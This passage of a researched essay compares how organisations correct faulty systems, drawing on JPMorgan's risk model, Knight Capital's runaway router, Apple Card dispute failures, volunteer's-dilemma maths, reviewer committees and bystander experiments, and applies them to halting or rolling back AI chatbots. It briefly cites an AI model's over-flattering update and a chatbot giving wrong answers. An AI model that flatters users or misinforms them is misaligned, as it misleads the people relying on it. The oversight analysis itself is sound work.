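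Hindsight also distorts the record. Some of the 2013 emails about the deposit machines, read alone, look like statements that the bank was failing to report transactions. The judge in the Federal Court of Australia read them alongside the surrounding messages and concluded that the staff were raising a possibility, which their colleagues then appeared to rule out. An investigator who already knows about the 53,506 late reports can easily mistake that possibility for a statement of fact. The court had the advantage that lawyers for both sides could test the evidence, but it was deciding whether the bank had misled investors, not why its staff had let the matter drop.

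The most reliable evidence in these cases comes from documents written before their writers knew the outcome. PwC warned about unclear accountabilities in 2011, before the new transaction code existed. The auditors reported in 2014 that the collateral system had no owner, when they had no scandal to explain. In October 2013, an employee asked who should own the problem with the two deposits. The employee had no reason to shift blame, because nobody yet knew that anyone was to blame.

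## Faulty models and software in finance: JPMorgan, Knight Capital and Apple Card

A code missing from a program caused the late reports at Commonwealth Bank, but the three inquiries dealt mostly with people's conduct. Three other cases from finance are closer to a misbehaving AI system because a model or program itself needed correcting. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase adopted a faulty model for measuring risk, and the broker Knight Capital released a faulty trading program. From 2020, software on iPhones failed to pass on complaints from users of the Apple Card, a credit card Apple offered with Goldman Sachs.

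### JPMorgan's risk model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office managed $350 billion of the bank's spare deposits. Early in 2012, traders in its London office made a huge bet on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The bet lost at least $6.2 billion that year. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reconstructs the events from nearly 90,000 documents, recorded telephone calls and interviews. Several former London employees declined interviews, but their emails survive.

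Value-at-risk is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in one day of ordinary trading. JPMorgan calculated it by averaging the losses on the worst 33 of the previous 264 trading days, and expected to lose more than that average on about five days in a hundred.

The unit's value-at-risk limit was $95 million and the whole bank's was $125 million. On 16 January 2012 the unit's trades pushed both the unit and the bank over their limits, and the bank stayed over for four days. The unit's risk officers told senior managers that a new model, then awaiting approval, would cut the unit's value-at-risk by 44%. They did not make the traders sell. On 23 January the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer raised the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. The new model took effect on 27 January and reduced the unit's figure for that day from $132 million to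 $66 million, with no change in positions.

Someone had recommended lowering the unit's value-at-risk limit to $70 million to match the new model, but the bank left it at $95 million. This gave the traders room to buy more, and the portfolio grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March. On 6 April the unit's value-at-risk was $68 million under the new model and would have been $192 million under the old one. The unit still broke other limits, and in all it exceeded its limits and advisories more than 330 times between January and April.

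| Task | Who had it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Building the model | A senior analyst who worked with the traders | Had never designed a value-at-risk model and felt "rushed" |
| Approving it | The Model Review Group, in the bank's risk division | Found problems, set no dates for repairs and approved it anyway |
| Running it | The same analyst | Entered data into spreadsheets by hand, often for hours a day |
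| Setting limits | Dimon and the chief risk officer for the bank, the unit's head for the unit | Raised the limits, then did not lower the unit's to suit the new model |
| Supervising the bank | The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | Received emails about the change and asked no questions |

The group that approved models could presumably also withdraw its approval, but neither it nor the unit's risk staff checked whether the analyst had automated the spreadsheets, as the approval required. The traders and their reviewers were also not clearly separate. The unit's chief market risk officer in London had designed the old model and was listed as a co-author of the new one. When the unit exceeded its limit, this officer recommended waiting for the new model.

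JPMorgan had a reasonable case for replacing the old model. Losses should have exceeded the model's estimate on 12 or 13 days a year, but the analyst told the Senate investigators that this had not happened once in the previous year. If each of 250 trading days had an independent 5% chance of a larger loss, the probability of a year without any would be 0.95²⁵⁰, or about three in a million. Calm days tend to cluster, so the true probability was higher, but the old model's estimates were probably still too high. JPMorgan said it had wanted a more accurate model that met new international capital rules.

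But the traders also wanted a lower figure. In December 2011 the head of the unit's credit trading proposed a $13 billion cut in its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold. More than half of the cut was to come from changing models. In January the same executive told the analyst to "keep the pressure on our friends" in the teams that reviewed models. JPMorgan normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months, but did not do so this time. Nobody asked why the figure had halved. The analyst had predicted in writing that the new method would give higher figures, and was "very surprised" when investigators later revealed the size of the drop.

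Errors caused part of the drop. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the bank's investigation, which described staff copying and pasting data between spreadsheets. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported that a formula error also lowered the result. According to the bank, one calculation error probably halved the volatility the model measured.

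In early March another measure estimated that the portfolio would lose $6.3 billion over a year of severe market stress. Technical problems had prevented the bank from calculating this measure for the previous five weeks. The unit's chief market risk officer told the head of credit trading that the new numbers looked "like garbage". The head of the bank's modelling group replied that the model had not changed and that the portfolio had grown by $33 billion. The modelling group was independent and competent, but it could not make the traders sell. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations thought that the unit could still have avoided its largest trades, in the second half of March, if it had listened.

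The bank reversed the model change only after the trades had become public. Newspapers reported the trades on 6 April, and on 10 April the portfolio lost $415 million, about six times the daily value-at-risk that the bank published three days later. On 18 April the London risk officer reported that faulty market data had made the value-at-risk about $10 million too low for five business days. On 10 May, when its quarterly report was due, JPMorgan disclosed losses of nearly $2 billion and announced that it had returned to the old model. It revised the unit's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. This sequence suggests that the losses and the approaching report, rather than a routine check, prompted the reversal.

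Restoring the old model was easy because the bank still had it. But the traders had already bought positions that were hard to sell, and the losses more than tripled after the rollback.

Dimon was the most senior person with a formal duty to act when the bank broke its limit. His whole reply to the request for a higher limit was "I approve", and he later told investigators that such decisions normally took "seconds" because he relied on his risk staff. An accountable owner who approves whatever the reviewers recommend adds little to their review. In JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), the bank's managers criticised the unit's judgement, execution and escalation of problems, and said that scrutiny had not kept pace with the portfolio.

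### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

JPMorgan had months to correct its model, but Knight Capital had less than an hour to correct its software. Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the fault originated in Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003.

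Power Peg was part of a router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Power Peg counted the shares traded and stopped once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router without retesting Power Peg. After that, nothing made Power Peg stop, and Knight left it on its servers.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a marker on an order that activates a function. Technicians installed the code in stages from 27 July, but one of them missed the last of the eight servers. As a result, the flag activated the new code on seven servers but Power Peg on the eighth.

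| Time on 1 August 2012 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:01 | A Knight system begins emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 such emails before the market opens, and nobody acts on them |
| 9:30 | The market opens and the eighth server starts sending orders without stopping. Senior staff see large positions building up in an account for unmatched trades |
| 9:30 to about 10:15 | Technicians look for the cause while the router keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven correct servers, and Power Peg starts there too |
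| About 10:15 | Knight stops the orders, after more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks |

The router had been processing just 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute of trading.

Rolling back the new code was a natural thing to try, since the latest change often causes a new fault. It made matters worse because the technicians restored the old program while customers' orders still carried the flag that activated Power Peg. Power Peg had done no harm for nine years only because no order had activated it. Knight's earlier version had worked well until the orders it received changed, whereas OpenAI's earlier model already had the goblin habit.

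Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check an installation on the router, although other groups at the firm had written procedures for releasing code. The SEC thought a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server. Knight also lacked procedures for responding to serious incidents. Without clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, its technicians concentrated on finding the fault and left the system running.

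Stopping trading unnecessarily would have delayed some customers' orders and might have cost Knight some business. Failing to stop it was far more expensive, at $10 million a minute, and no committee could have met in time. Even if one person had had the authority to stop trading, Knight would have lost money while that person worked out what was happening. Knight's monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not show the limits on each account and ran late when trading was heavy. The account that filled up had a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected that limit to a control that could block further orders. Knight knew how to build automatic shutdowns, because one of its trading groups already had them for some strategies.

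An earlier accident had given Knight a reason to review its controls. In October 2011 staff forgot to remove test data after a weekend exercise, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million when trading resumed. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether other systems could send wrong orders.

Knight also had a formally accountable executive. The SEC's market access rule required the chief executive to certify each year that the firm's controls complied. In March 2012 the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, after eight senior employees had signed a similarly worded report. The SEC considered the wording an unintentional drafting error, and all nine signatories believed that the firm was compliant. But the reviews behind the certificate had not covered whether the router itself could malfunction, so the signatures did not reduce that risk.

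Without admitting or denying the findings, Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

### Apple Card's missing disputes

JPMorgan and Knight each controlled their whole system, whereas the Apple Card depended on two companies. Apple designed the software customers used to manage the card, while Goldman Sachs lent the money and investigated disputed charges. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published its findings in two orders, *In the Matter of Apple Inc* (2024) and *In the Matter of Goldman Sachs Bank USA* (2024). Both companies settled without admitting or denying the findings.

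To dispute a charge, a customer pressed "Report an Issue" in Apple's Wallet app, chose the type of problem and sent a ready-made message. Apple was supposed to pass the dispute to Goldman. On 25 June 2020, Apple began sending customers who reported certain problems a link to another form, with the message "We'll need a little more information about this transaction." If they did not complete the form, Apple did not send the dispute to Goldman.

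Tens of thousands of disputes lapsed this way. Neither company had made clear that an unfinished form would end a dispute, and neither contacted the customers again or investigated their claims. Some customers waited a long time for refunds. Goldman also reported some of the disputed amounts to credit agencies as unpaid, which may have damaged customers' credit records.

The software probably did what its designers intended, since many online forms discard incomplete entries. But the card's terms allowed customers to contact Goldman through Apple's Messages app, so under consumer law the first message could already count as a formal notice of a billing error. The agreement between the companies clearly made Goldman responsible for investigating disputes, but this helped less when a dispute never reached Goldman.

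Goldman also mishandled many of the disputes that did arrive. Lenders must acknowledge a notice of a billing error within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. On 16 August 2019, four days before the card's launch, Goldman's board was told in a presentation that the disputes system was "not fully ready", but that there were no significant obstacles to launching. The launch was already more than five months behind its target date. Goldman had a financial reason not to wait, because under the contract Apple could seek $25 million for every 90 days of delay that Goldman caused.

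| | Apple | Goldman Sachs |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Design the dispute screens and send disputes to Goldman | Investigate disputes and reply to customers |
| Failure | Did not send tens of thousands of disputes | Sent about 157,000 acknowledgements and 145,000 decisions late or not at all |
| Period | June 2020 to at least July 2021 | August 2019 to at least December 2021 |
| Penalty | $25 million | $45 million, plus $19.8 million in redress for customers |
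| Status of the order | Ended on 22 September 2025 | No termination listed in July 2026 |

The penalties also cover misleading statements about interest-free payment plans, so they don't measure the harm from the disputes alone. Goldman's figures come from the bureau's case summary, *Goldman Sachs Bank USA* (2024).

Apple rejected the bureau's account of its conduct. Banking Dive quotes a spokesperson who called the problems "inadvertent" and said Apple had worked with Goldman to address them quickly after learning of them.

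The CFPB (2025) ended Apple's order after the company had paid its penalty, and waived any failure to comply with it. Apple was due five years of monitoring but was released after less than one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple, US Bank Latest to Exit CFPB Enforcement Actions Early*. The early release does not show that Apple had fixed its procedures. Reuters' *CFPB ends monitoring of Apple, U.S. Bank years ahead of schedule* (2025) links the decision to the Trump administration's efforts to reduce the bureau's oversight, under which the bureau also ended settlements with Toyota and Bank of America.

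### Warnings before the harm began

In three of the four failures, a person or system inside the company gave a warning before the harm started. The table combines the decision and execution lags because the date of the decision is rarely clear.

| Failure | Harm begins | First recorded warning | Detection lag | Decision and execution lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's model | 27 January 2012 | 25 January, when reviewers listed its problems | None | 15 weeks |
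| Knight's router | 9:30 on 1 August 2012 | 8:01, by automated email | None | 2 hours 15 minutes, including 45 minutes of trading |
| Apple's form | 25 June 2020 | Not known | Not known | At least 13 months, including any detection lag |
| Goldman's disputes system | 20 August 2019 | 16 August, in a presentation to the board | None | At least 27 months |

Apple said it acted quickly once it knew of the fault. If that is true, most of its delay was in detecting the fault. Apple has an obvious interest in saying so, but this is plausible, because customers who gave up on a form would have left few signs that something was wrong.

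The other detection lags look shorter than they were. Knight's emails were not designed as alerts, and staff did not normally read them. JPMorgan's reviewers thought the analyst could fix the problems after the launch. If the first real warning about that model was the email of 18 April, the detection lag was 12 weeks and the remaining lags totalled about three weeks. Many products launch with a similar list of known problems and cause no trouble, so a company that stopped every such launch would block many harmless ones.

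Even so, better detection alone would not have helped much in these three cases. Knight needed someone responsible for reading the emails, and JPMorgan needed someone to enforce the conditions of the model's approval. A named owner could have done either job, but would also have needed some independence from the people who wanted the product launched. The analyst who built and ran JPMorgan's model did not have that independence.

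### How far the comparison with AI models goes

Knight's router had a specified correct output. If a customer ordered 1,000 shares, the smaller orders the router sent should have added up to 1,000, and anything more was an error. A simple program could have compared the two totals and disconnected the router if it sent too many. Apple could likewise have compared the number of disputes customers submitted with the number that reached Goldman.

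Language models often have no specified correct output. There is no correct amount of praise for a customer's business plan, for example, so no simple program could have stopped the over-flattering update to GPT-4o as soon as it went too far. Staff first have to agree that the behaviour is a fault, which adds to the decision lag. Stop authority is also harder to use well, because whoever halts a model may be unable to prove afterwards that they were right to.

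Value-at-risk falls between these cases. Nobody could say what JPMorgan's figure should have been on a given day, but over a year the bank could count how often its losses exceeded the estimate. Companies can judge language models in the same way, by measuring how often a model gives harmful answers over thousands of conversations. But JPMorgan had a new profit or loss to check every day, while someone has to choose the conversations and mark the answers. If the product team does the marking, it may prefer the test that makes its model look better, as JPMorgan's traders preferred the model that gave a lower estimate.

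Some of what language models do can still be checked as strictly as a share order. The invented bank could have compared the fees its chatbot quoted with its fee schedule. Companies that let an AI system issue refunds or send emails can cap the amount or number, and stop the system automatically at the cap. These controls are most useful against the fastest failures, because an automated system may do most of its damage before anyone understands the first warning.

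Rolling back an AI model can fail much as Knight's rollback did, because developers and deployers often change the prompt, tools and data along with the model. An earlier model that worked well with the old prompt may behave badly with the new one, so engineers need to know which combinations they have tested, not only which model was safe. Restoring a model also does not undo what people or programs have done with its answers. JPMorgan went back to its old risk figures in May 2012, but it still owned the positions its traders had bought under the new ones.

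## Theory: why shared duties go undone and when more reviewers help

In October 2013 several employees of Commonwealth Bank knew of two large deposits that the bank had not reported. Any of them could have done the awkward extra work of pursuing the matter, which would have benefited the whole bank, but nobody did. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, offers an explanation that does not assume anyone was lazy or dishonest. Economists have also studied the related question of how many people should have to agree before an organisation stops something that may be harmless.

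### The volunteer's dilemma

In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), the sociologist Andreas Diekmann analyses a group of *N* people with a problem that any one of them can solve. If at least one person acts, everyone gains *b*, including those who did nothing. Each person who acts loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. If nobody acts, everyone gets nothing. Each person chooses without knowing what the others will do. For a bank employee, *b* might be the value of avoiding a scandal and *c* a week of unwelcome work.

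A person alone will act, since *b* − *c* is better than nothing. In a group, it pays to act if nobody else will and to hold back if somebody else will. The game therefore has *N* stable outcomes in which exactly one person volunteers, as Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, points out, but people in identical positions cannot tell which of them it should be. The other possibility is a symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which everyone acts with the same probability and nobody could do better by changing theirs. It follows in five steps:

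1. Let *q* be the probability that any given person does nothing.
2. Acting is worth *b* − *c* for certain.
3. Doing nothing is worth *b* unless the other *N* − 1 people also do nothing, so its average value is *b*(1 − *q*^(*N* − 1)).
4. People leave the choice to chance only if both options are worth the same. This requires *q*^(*N* − 1) = *c*/*b*, so *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N* − 1)).
5. The chance that all *N* people do nothing is *q*^*N* = (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1)).

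If acting costs a fifth of what it is worth to each person, *c*/*b* = 0.2 and the results are as follows.

| People who could act | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

As the group grows further, the chance that nobody acts approaches 20%, which is the ratio of cost to benefit. The average payoff is *b* − *c* whatever the size of the group, so people gain nothing from having colleagues who might do the job for them.

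The formula also implies that an organisation can get the same improvement by making it easier to act. If the cost of acting falls from a fifth of the benefit to a twentieth, the chance that all ten people do nothing drops from 17% to just under 4%, about the same as for two people at the higher cost.

These numbers depend on several assumptions, including that people cannot talk to each other. Diekmann notes that only free communication gives the group a definite answer, presumably because its members can then agree on who will act. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) shows that when people can see what the others do but cannot coordinate, each must decide how long to wait for someone else to act. This version, in which waiting also does harm, is closer to the decision lag at the invented bank, where six teams each had a reason to hold back.

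Diekmann also assumes that every volunteer does all the work, but this matters less. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, finds that larger groups still fail more often when only one of the volunteers has to do it. A more doubtful assumption is that everyone knows about the fault and could correct it alone. The analyst at the invented bank could log a possible fault but not change the chatbot's prompt.

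People also volunteer more than the model predicts. In Diekmann's 1993 experiment, students chose whether to give up half of a possible reward so that everyone in their group would get something. In pairs, 39% declined, against a predicted 50%, and in groups of five, 72% declined, against a predicted 84%. At these rates, about 15% of randomly formed pairs and 19% of randomly formed groups of five would have had no volunteer. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), this is typical of experiments, which confirm that each person is less likely to act in a larger group, but usually not that the group is more likely to fail. The model is therefore a better guide to why each person holds back than to how often a problem goes uncorrected.

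### Naming an owner

Once an organisation names an owner, everyone knows which of the *N* stable outcomes to expect. The others hold back, so the owner is in the same position as a person alone, who always acts. Authority to stop the system also makes it easier for the owner to act, because the owner has fewer people to persuade.

Diekmann's experiment gives some indirect evidence for this, because in some pairs acting cost one student less than the other. When the costs were 10 and 50 points, out of a reward of 100, 95% of the low-cost students acted and only 19% of the high-cost students did. The students had worked out for themselves who the natural volunteer was. When the costs were 40 and 50 points, the gap narrowed to 67% and 45%. In groups of five with the same small difference in cost, the pattern reversed, with 30% of the lower-cost students acting and 56% of the others. Each condition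 had only about 30 students, but the results suggest that it is not enough for one team to be slightly better placed than the rest. A later study by Przepiorka and Diekmann of who punishes people for breaking a norm, *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, reached a more favourable conclusion about unequal groups.

The zero in the table also depends on the owner finding it worthwhile to act, which Carrie Tolstedt at Wells Fargo apparently did not. If everyone else stands back, the chance that nobody acts is the chance that the owner doesn't. With *c*/*b* at 0.2, naming an owner is better than leaving the problem to ten equal colleagues only if the owner fails to act less than 17% of the time, and better than leaving it to two only if the owner fails less than 4% of the time.

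An organisation can add a penalty, *p*, for leaving a fault uncorrected. The owner then acts whenever *c* is less than *b* + *p*, even if correcting the fault would not be worthwhile without the penalty. The penalty works only if someone finds out about the fault and imposes it, which is why Bovens's definition of accountability includes a forum as well as an actor.

### Three reviewers and two kinds of error

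In the volunteer's dilemma everyone knows that something is wrong, whereas the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz consider people who are unsure. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), they assume that everyone who judges a project sometimes rejects a good one or accepts a bad one, and ask how an organisation's structure affects how many errors of each kind it makes. In their model, a hierarchy requires approval at every level, while a polyarchy requires approval from only one unit. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds committees, which accept a project if at least *k* of their *n* members approve.

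The same mathematics applies if the "project" is a proposal to stop an AI system. If each reviewer independently votes to stop with probability *p*, the chance of at least *k* votes out of *n* is

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* reviewers from *n*.

Suppose three reviewers independently judge a system's behaviour, and each spots harmful behaviour 80% of the time and wrongly flags harmless behaviour 10% of the time. If any one of them can stop the system, harmful behaviour continues only when all three miss it, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%. But the chance that at least one flags harmless behaviour is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. Under majority rule, the chance of stopping harmful behaviour is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³, or 89.6%. The last two columns of the table assume 1,000 alarms, of which 100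 concern behaviour that really is harmful.

| Who must vote to stop | Harmful behaviour stopped | Harmless behaviour stopped | Missed corrections | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer | 80% | 10% | 20 | 90 |
| Any one of three | 99.2% | 27.1% | 1 | 244 |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 2.8% | 10 | 25 |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.1% | 49 | 1 |

Majority rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer. Letting any one of the three reviewers stop the system prevents about 10 more missed corrections than majority rule but causes 219 more false stops, so it is worth doing only if a missed correction does at least 23 times as much damage as a false stop. That was probably true of Knight Capital's router but not of ChatGPT's goblins. Requiring all three reviewers to vote for a stop makes sense only if a false stop does at least about 1.6 times as much damage as a missed correction.

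These thresholds depend on how many alarms are real. If half were real, letting any one reviewer stop the system would be worthwhile once a missed correction did about 2.5 times as much damage as a false stop. Sah and Stiglitz prove that a committee should require more agreement when the proposals it receives are worse, which here means that more alarms are false or that false stops do more damage. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, concludes that pure hierarchies and polyarchies are usually inefficient, which also favours rules between the two extremes.

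Requiring more signatures prevents more harmful launches, but it also prevents more rollbacks that are needed. If a launch needs all three reviewers to sign, any one of them can block it, and they will block 99.2% of harmful launches. If a rollback also needs all three signatures, they will approve only 51.2% of the rollbacks that are needed. A company that uses its launch procedure for rollbacks is therefore as cautious about withdrawing a model as it is about releasing one.

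### Waiting for signatures

Sah and Stiglitz point out that delay depends on the order of the reviews as well as their number. Members of a committee can examine a proposal at the same time, whereas each level of a hierarchy waits for the one below. Suppose, for example, that each review takes two days and harmful behaviour lasts 30 days if the reviewers fail to stop it.

| Arrangement | Days until the system stops, if the reviewers agree to stop it | Average days that harmful behaviour lasts |
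|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer | 2 | 7.6 |
| Any one of three, working at once | 2 | 2.2 |
| Two of three, working at once | 2 | 4.9 |
| All three, working at once | 2 | 15.7 |
| All three, in sequence | 6 | 17.7 |

When all three reviewers recognise a fault, having them sign off one after another instead of at the same time triples the wait. At the invented bank, where the chatbot gave 100 wrong answers a day, customers would get 600 wrong answers instead of 200. On average, however, reviewing in sequence makes a harmful fault last only two days longer, while requiring unanimity instead of a majority adds almost 11 days. Giving fewer people a veto therefore reduces the delay much more than running the reviews in parallel does.

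Reviews in sequence do save labour. When the behaviour is harmless, the first reviewer closes the case 90% of the time, so each false alarm takes an average of 1.1 reviews instead of the committee's three. Committees also cause delays that the table leaves out. The committee at Credit Suisse met monthly, so a problem could wait weeks before members discussed it. Sharing information also takes time. If each member has to brief every other member separately, three people need six briefings and ten people need 90.

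### Scott Sagan's warning about redundancy

These calculations assume that reviewers make mistakes independently and work as hard in a group as they would alone. The political scientist Scott Sagan disputes both assumptions in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the September 11 attacks, experts urged the US Congress to post more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan warned that more guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons.

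Extra safeguards can fail together because of a common-mode error, a single fault that disables them all. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Sagan's example of an aircraft that can fly on one engine. An extra engine helps if the others fail, but it can also explode and destroy them. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines. If each engine has a 1% chance of failing, the risk of losing the aircraft is 1% with one engine, 0.8% with two and 1.2% with three. Similarly, each extra guard might be an insider who helps the attackers. At Knight Capital, technicians trying to repair the router similarly spread the fault from one server to the other seven.

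Reviewers can also share a blind spot, for example because they all rely on the same report. Suppose that in 10% of harmful cases the report omits the problem, so all three reviewers miss it, and that each reviewer still catches 80% of cases overall. If any one of them may stop the system, together they catch 89.9% of harmful cases, instead of the 99.2% they would catch if their misses were independent. They therefore miss about 13 times as many. Adding more reviewers who rely on the same report could not raise the share caught above 90%.

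Sagan calls the second problem "social shirking". Unlike spare engines, people know they have backups, and they may take less care because they expect a colleague to catch what they miss. The designer Don Norman supports Sagan in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), citing NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because switches were installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman suspects that the fault survived partly because there were so many reviewers, but we can't tell from this case whether ten would have found it.

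The third problem, overcompensation, occurs when people take more risks because they trust a backup. Sagan applies this to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in a booster rocket. Four managers at the company that made the booster first supported a delay, then changed their minds after an official reminded them of the second seal. The cold had affected both seals. Others attribute the decision to pressure to launch, or to a gradual acceptance of risk within NASA, and the same facts fit those explanations fairly well. A product team could likewise overcompensate by releasing a doubtful model because it trusts the safety team to roll it back.

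Norman adds a fourth problem. Conscientious employees get round safeguards that stop them doing their jobs, for instance by propping open a locked door. If a correction needs too many signatures, staff may quietly fix the chatbot's mistakes by hand instead.

### Replies to Sagan

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that guards affect each other's work but shows how much Sagan's result depends on the assumed size of that effect. Sagan assumes that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each guard added. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

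| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | Over 99% |

Bunn considers multiplication more plausible, because many sites employ large numbers of guards and their managers evidently do not think six guards are useless. Larger teams also allow a rule that nobody performs a critical task alone, which Knight did not have for its router.

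Majority rule looks best when all three reviewers do the work, but it leaves less room for shirking than a rule that lets any one of them stop the system. If any one may stop it, each reviewer's detection rate would have to fall from 80% to below 42% before the three caught harmful behaviour less often than one diligent reviewer. Under majority rule, a fall to below 71% would be enough.

In *Redundancy and Reliability*, Cheng (2005) calculates how much effort people will put into monitoring a system when each weighs that effort against the punishment everyone will receive if the system crashes. Adding a person always leads the others to make slightly less effort, but this doesn't necessarily make a crash more likely. Extra people help if each successive halving of a person's chance of missing a fault takes more effort than the last. If each halving takes the same effort, extra people make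 no difference, and if each takes less than the last, they make a crash more likely. The first case seems the most natural for reviewing a chatbot, since reviewers can do the easy checks first, but Cheng has no data on this.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated all three of Sagan's problems. Only the common-mode error reduced security by itself. In the conference version, shirking wasted guards and made infiltration worse, because the site kept hiring to make up for the lost effort. But that version assumed that a guard's effectiveness never fell below 55%, which ruled out the collapse in Sagan's example. Security recovered when managers' capacity to supervise grew with the number of guards.

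Engineers have a more practical objection. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argues that Sagan's article exaggerated the dangers, and distinguishes between failures that spread from one component to another and failures that share an outside cause. This distinction is useful for reviewers because the remedies differ. If one influential reviewer tends to sway the others, they can record their votes before they talk, but if they all rely on one faulty report, they need another source of evidence.

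Ghaffarzadegan reports that another critic, Apostolakis, doubted that guards count as redundant, because a single guard cannot necessarily do the whole job. The same doubt applies to a review panel of a lawyer, an engineer and a customer service manager, since each may be the only one able to recognise a certain kind of fault. Under majority rule, the two who cannot see the fault could then outvote the one who can.

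Westrum, in *Increasing the number of guards at nuclear power plants*, thinks that a site's culture matters more than its number of guards, and that adding guards to a badly run plant would achieve little. Neither Sagan nor the critics had the measurements to settle the matter. Bunn suggests getting them from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage. Bunn would have outsiders design the exercises, because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they might shirk. An AI company could do something similar by planting known faults in a test version of a chatbot and comparing how many one reviewer catches, and how quickly, with how three reviewers do.

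## Experiments on shared responsibility and on reversing one's own decisions

Sagan and his critics had no measurements of shirking, but psychologists and economists have studied similar behaviour since the 1960s by setting up situations in which anyone could help and counting how many did. Overall, their experiments suggest that sharing a duty delays action more often than it prevents it. Other experiments studied people responsible for a decision that had gone wrong, and in some of them, these people were slow to abandon it.

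### A staged seizure

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) describes an experiment prompted by 1964 press reports that 38 people in New York had watched a man murder Kitty Genovese without calling the police. Later research found no evidence of so many passive witnesses. The researchers recruited 72 students, 59 of them women, at New York University. Each student sat alone in a room and joined what seemed to be a group discussion of college life over an intercom. Only one microphone worked at a time, and the other voices were recordings. One of the recorded speakers mentioned being prone to seizures, and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help. The researchers timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the seizure.

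| Bystanders, including the student | Students tested | Reported before the voice cut off | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

The victim needed only one person to report the seizure, so Darley and Latané also calculated the chance that at least one member of a real group would have done so. By the time the victim's voice cut off, that chance was about 85% whether there were one, two or five bystanders. But after 45 seconds, a lone bystander had about a 50% chance of having gone for help, while nobody who believed there were five bystanders had done so. Sharing responsibility therefore lengthened the equivalent of the decision lag but had little effect on whether help eventually came.

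This calculation assumes that people decide independently, as the students did because they could not hear each other. Colleagues who see each other do nothing may conclude that nothing is wrong, and a real group would then do worse than calculated.

Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they did not seem indifferent. Darley and Latané thought these students were still undecided about helping, torn between guilt about doing nothing and fear of overreacting and ruining the experiment. An employee who suspects a fault in a chatbot has a similar reason to hesitate, because stopping it over a false alarm would be embarrassing.

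### Bicycle thieves and street fights

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from experiments with more than 7,700 participants. The presence of other people reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. The effect was weaker when the situation seemed dangerous, when the perpetrator was present and when helping carried a physical risk. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise a dangerous emergency sooner, and that other bystanders can offer physical support. The effect was also weaker when the bystanders knew each other, and when the other bystanders were real participants rather than actors told to do nothing.

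The bystander effect can also reverse. *The Positive Bystander Effect* (Fischer and Greitemeyer, 2013) found that people were more likely to intervene in staged bicycle thefts when a passive bystander was nearby, at least if they expected serious consequences for themselves.

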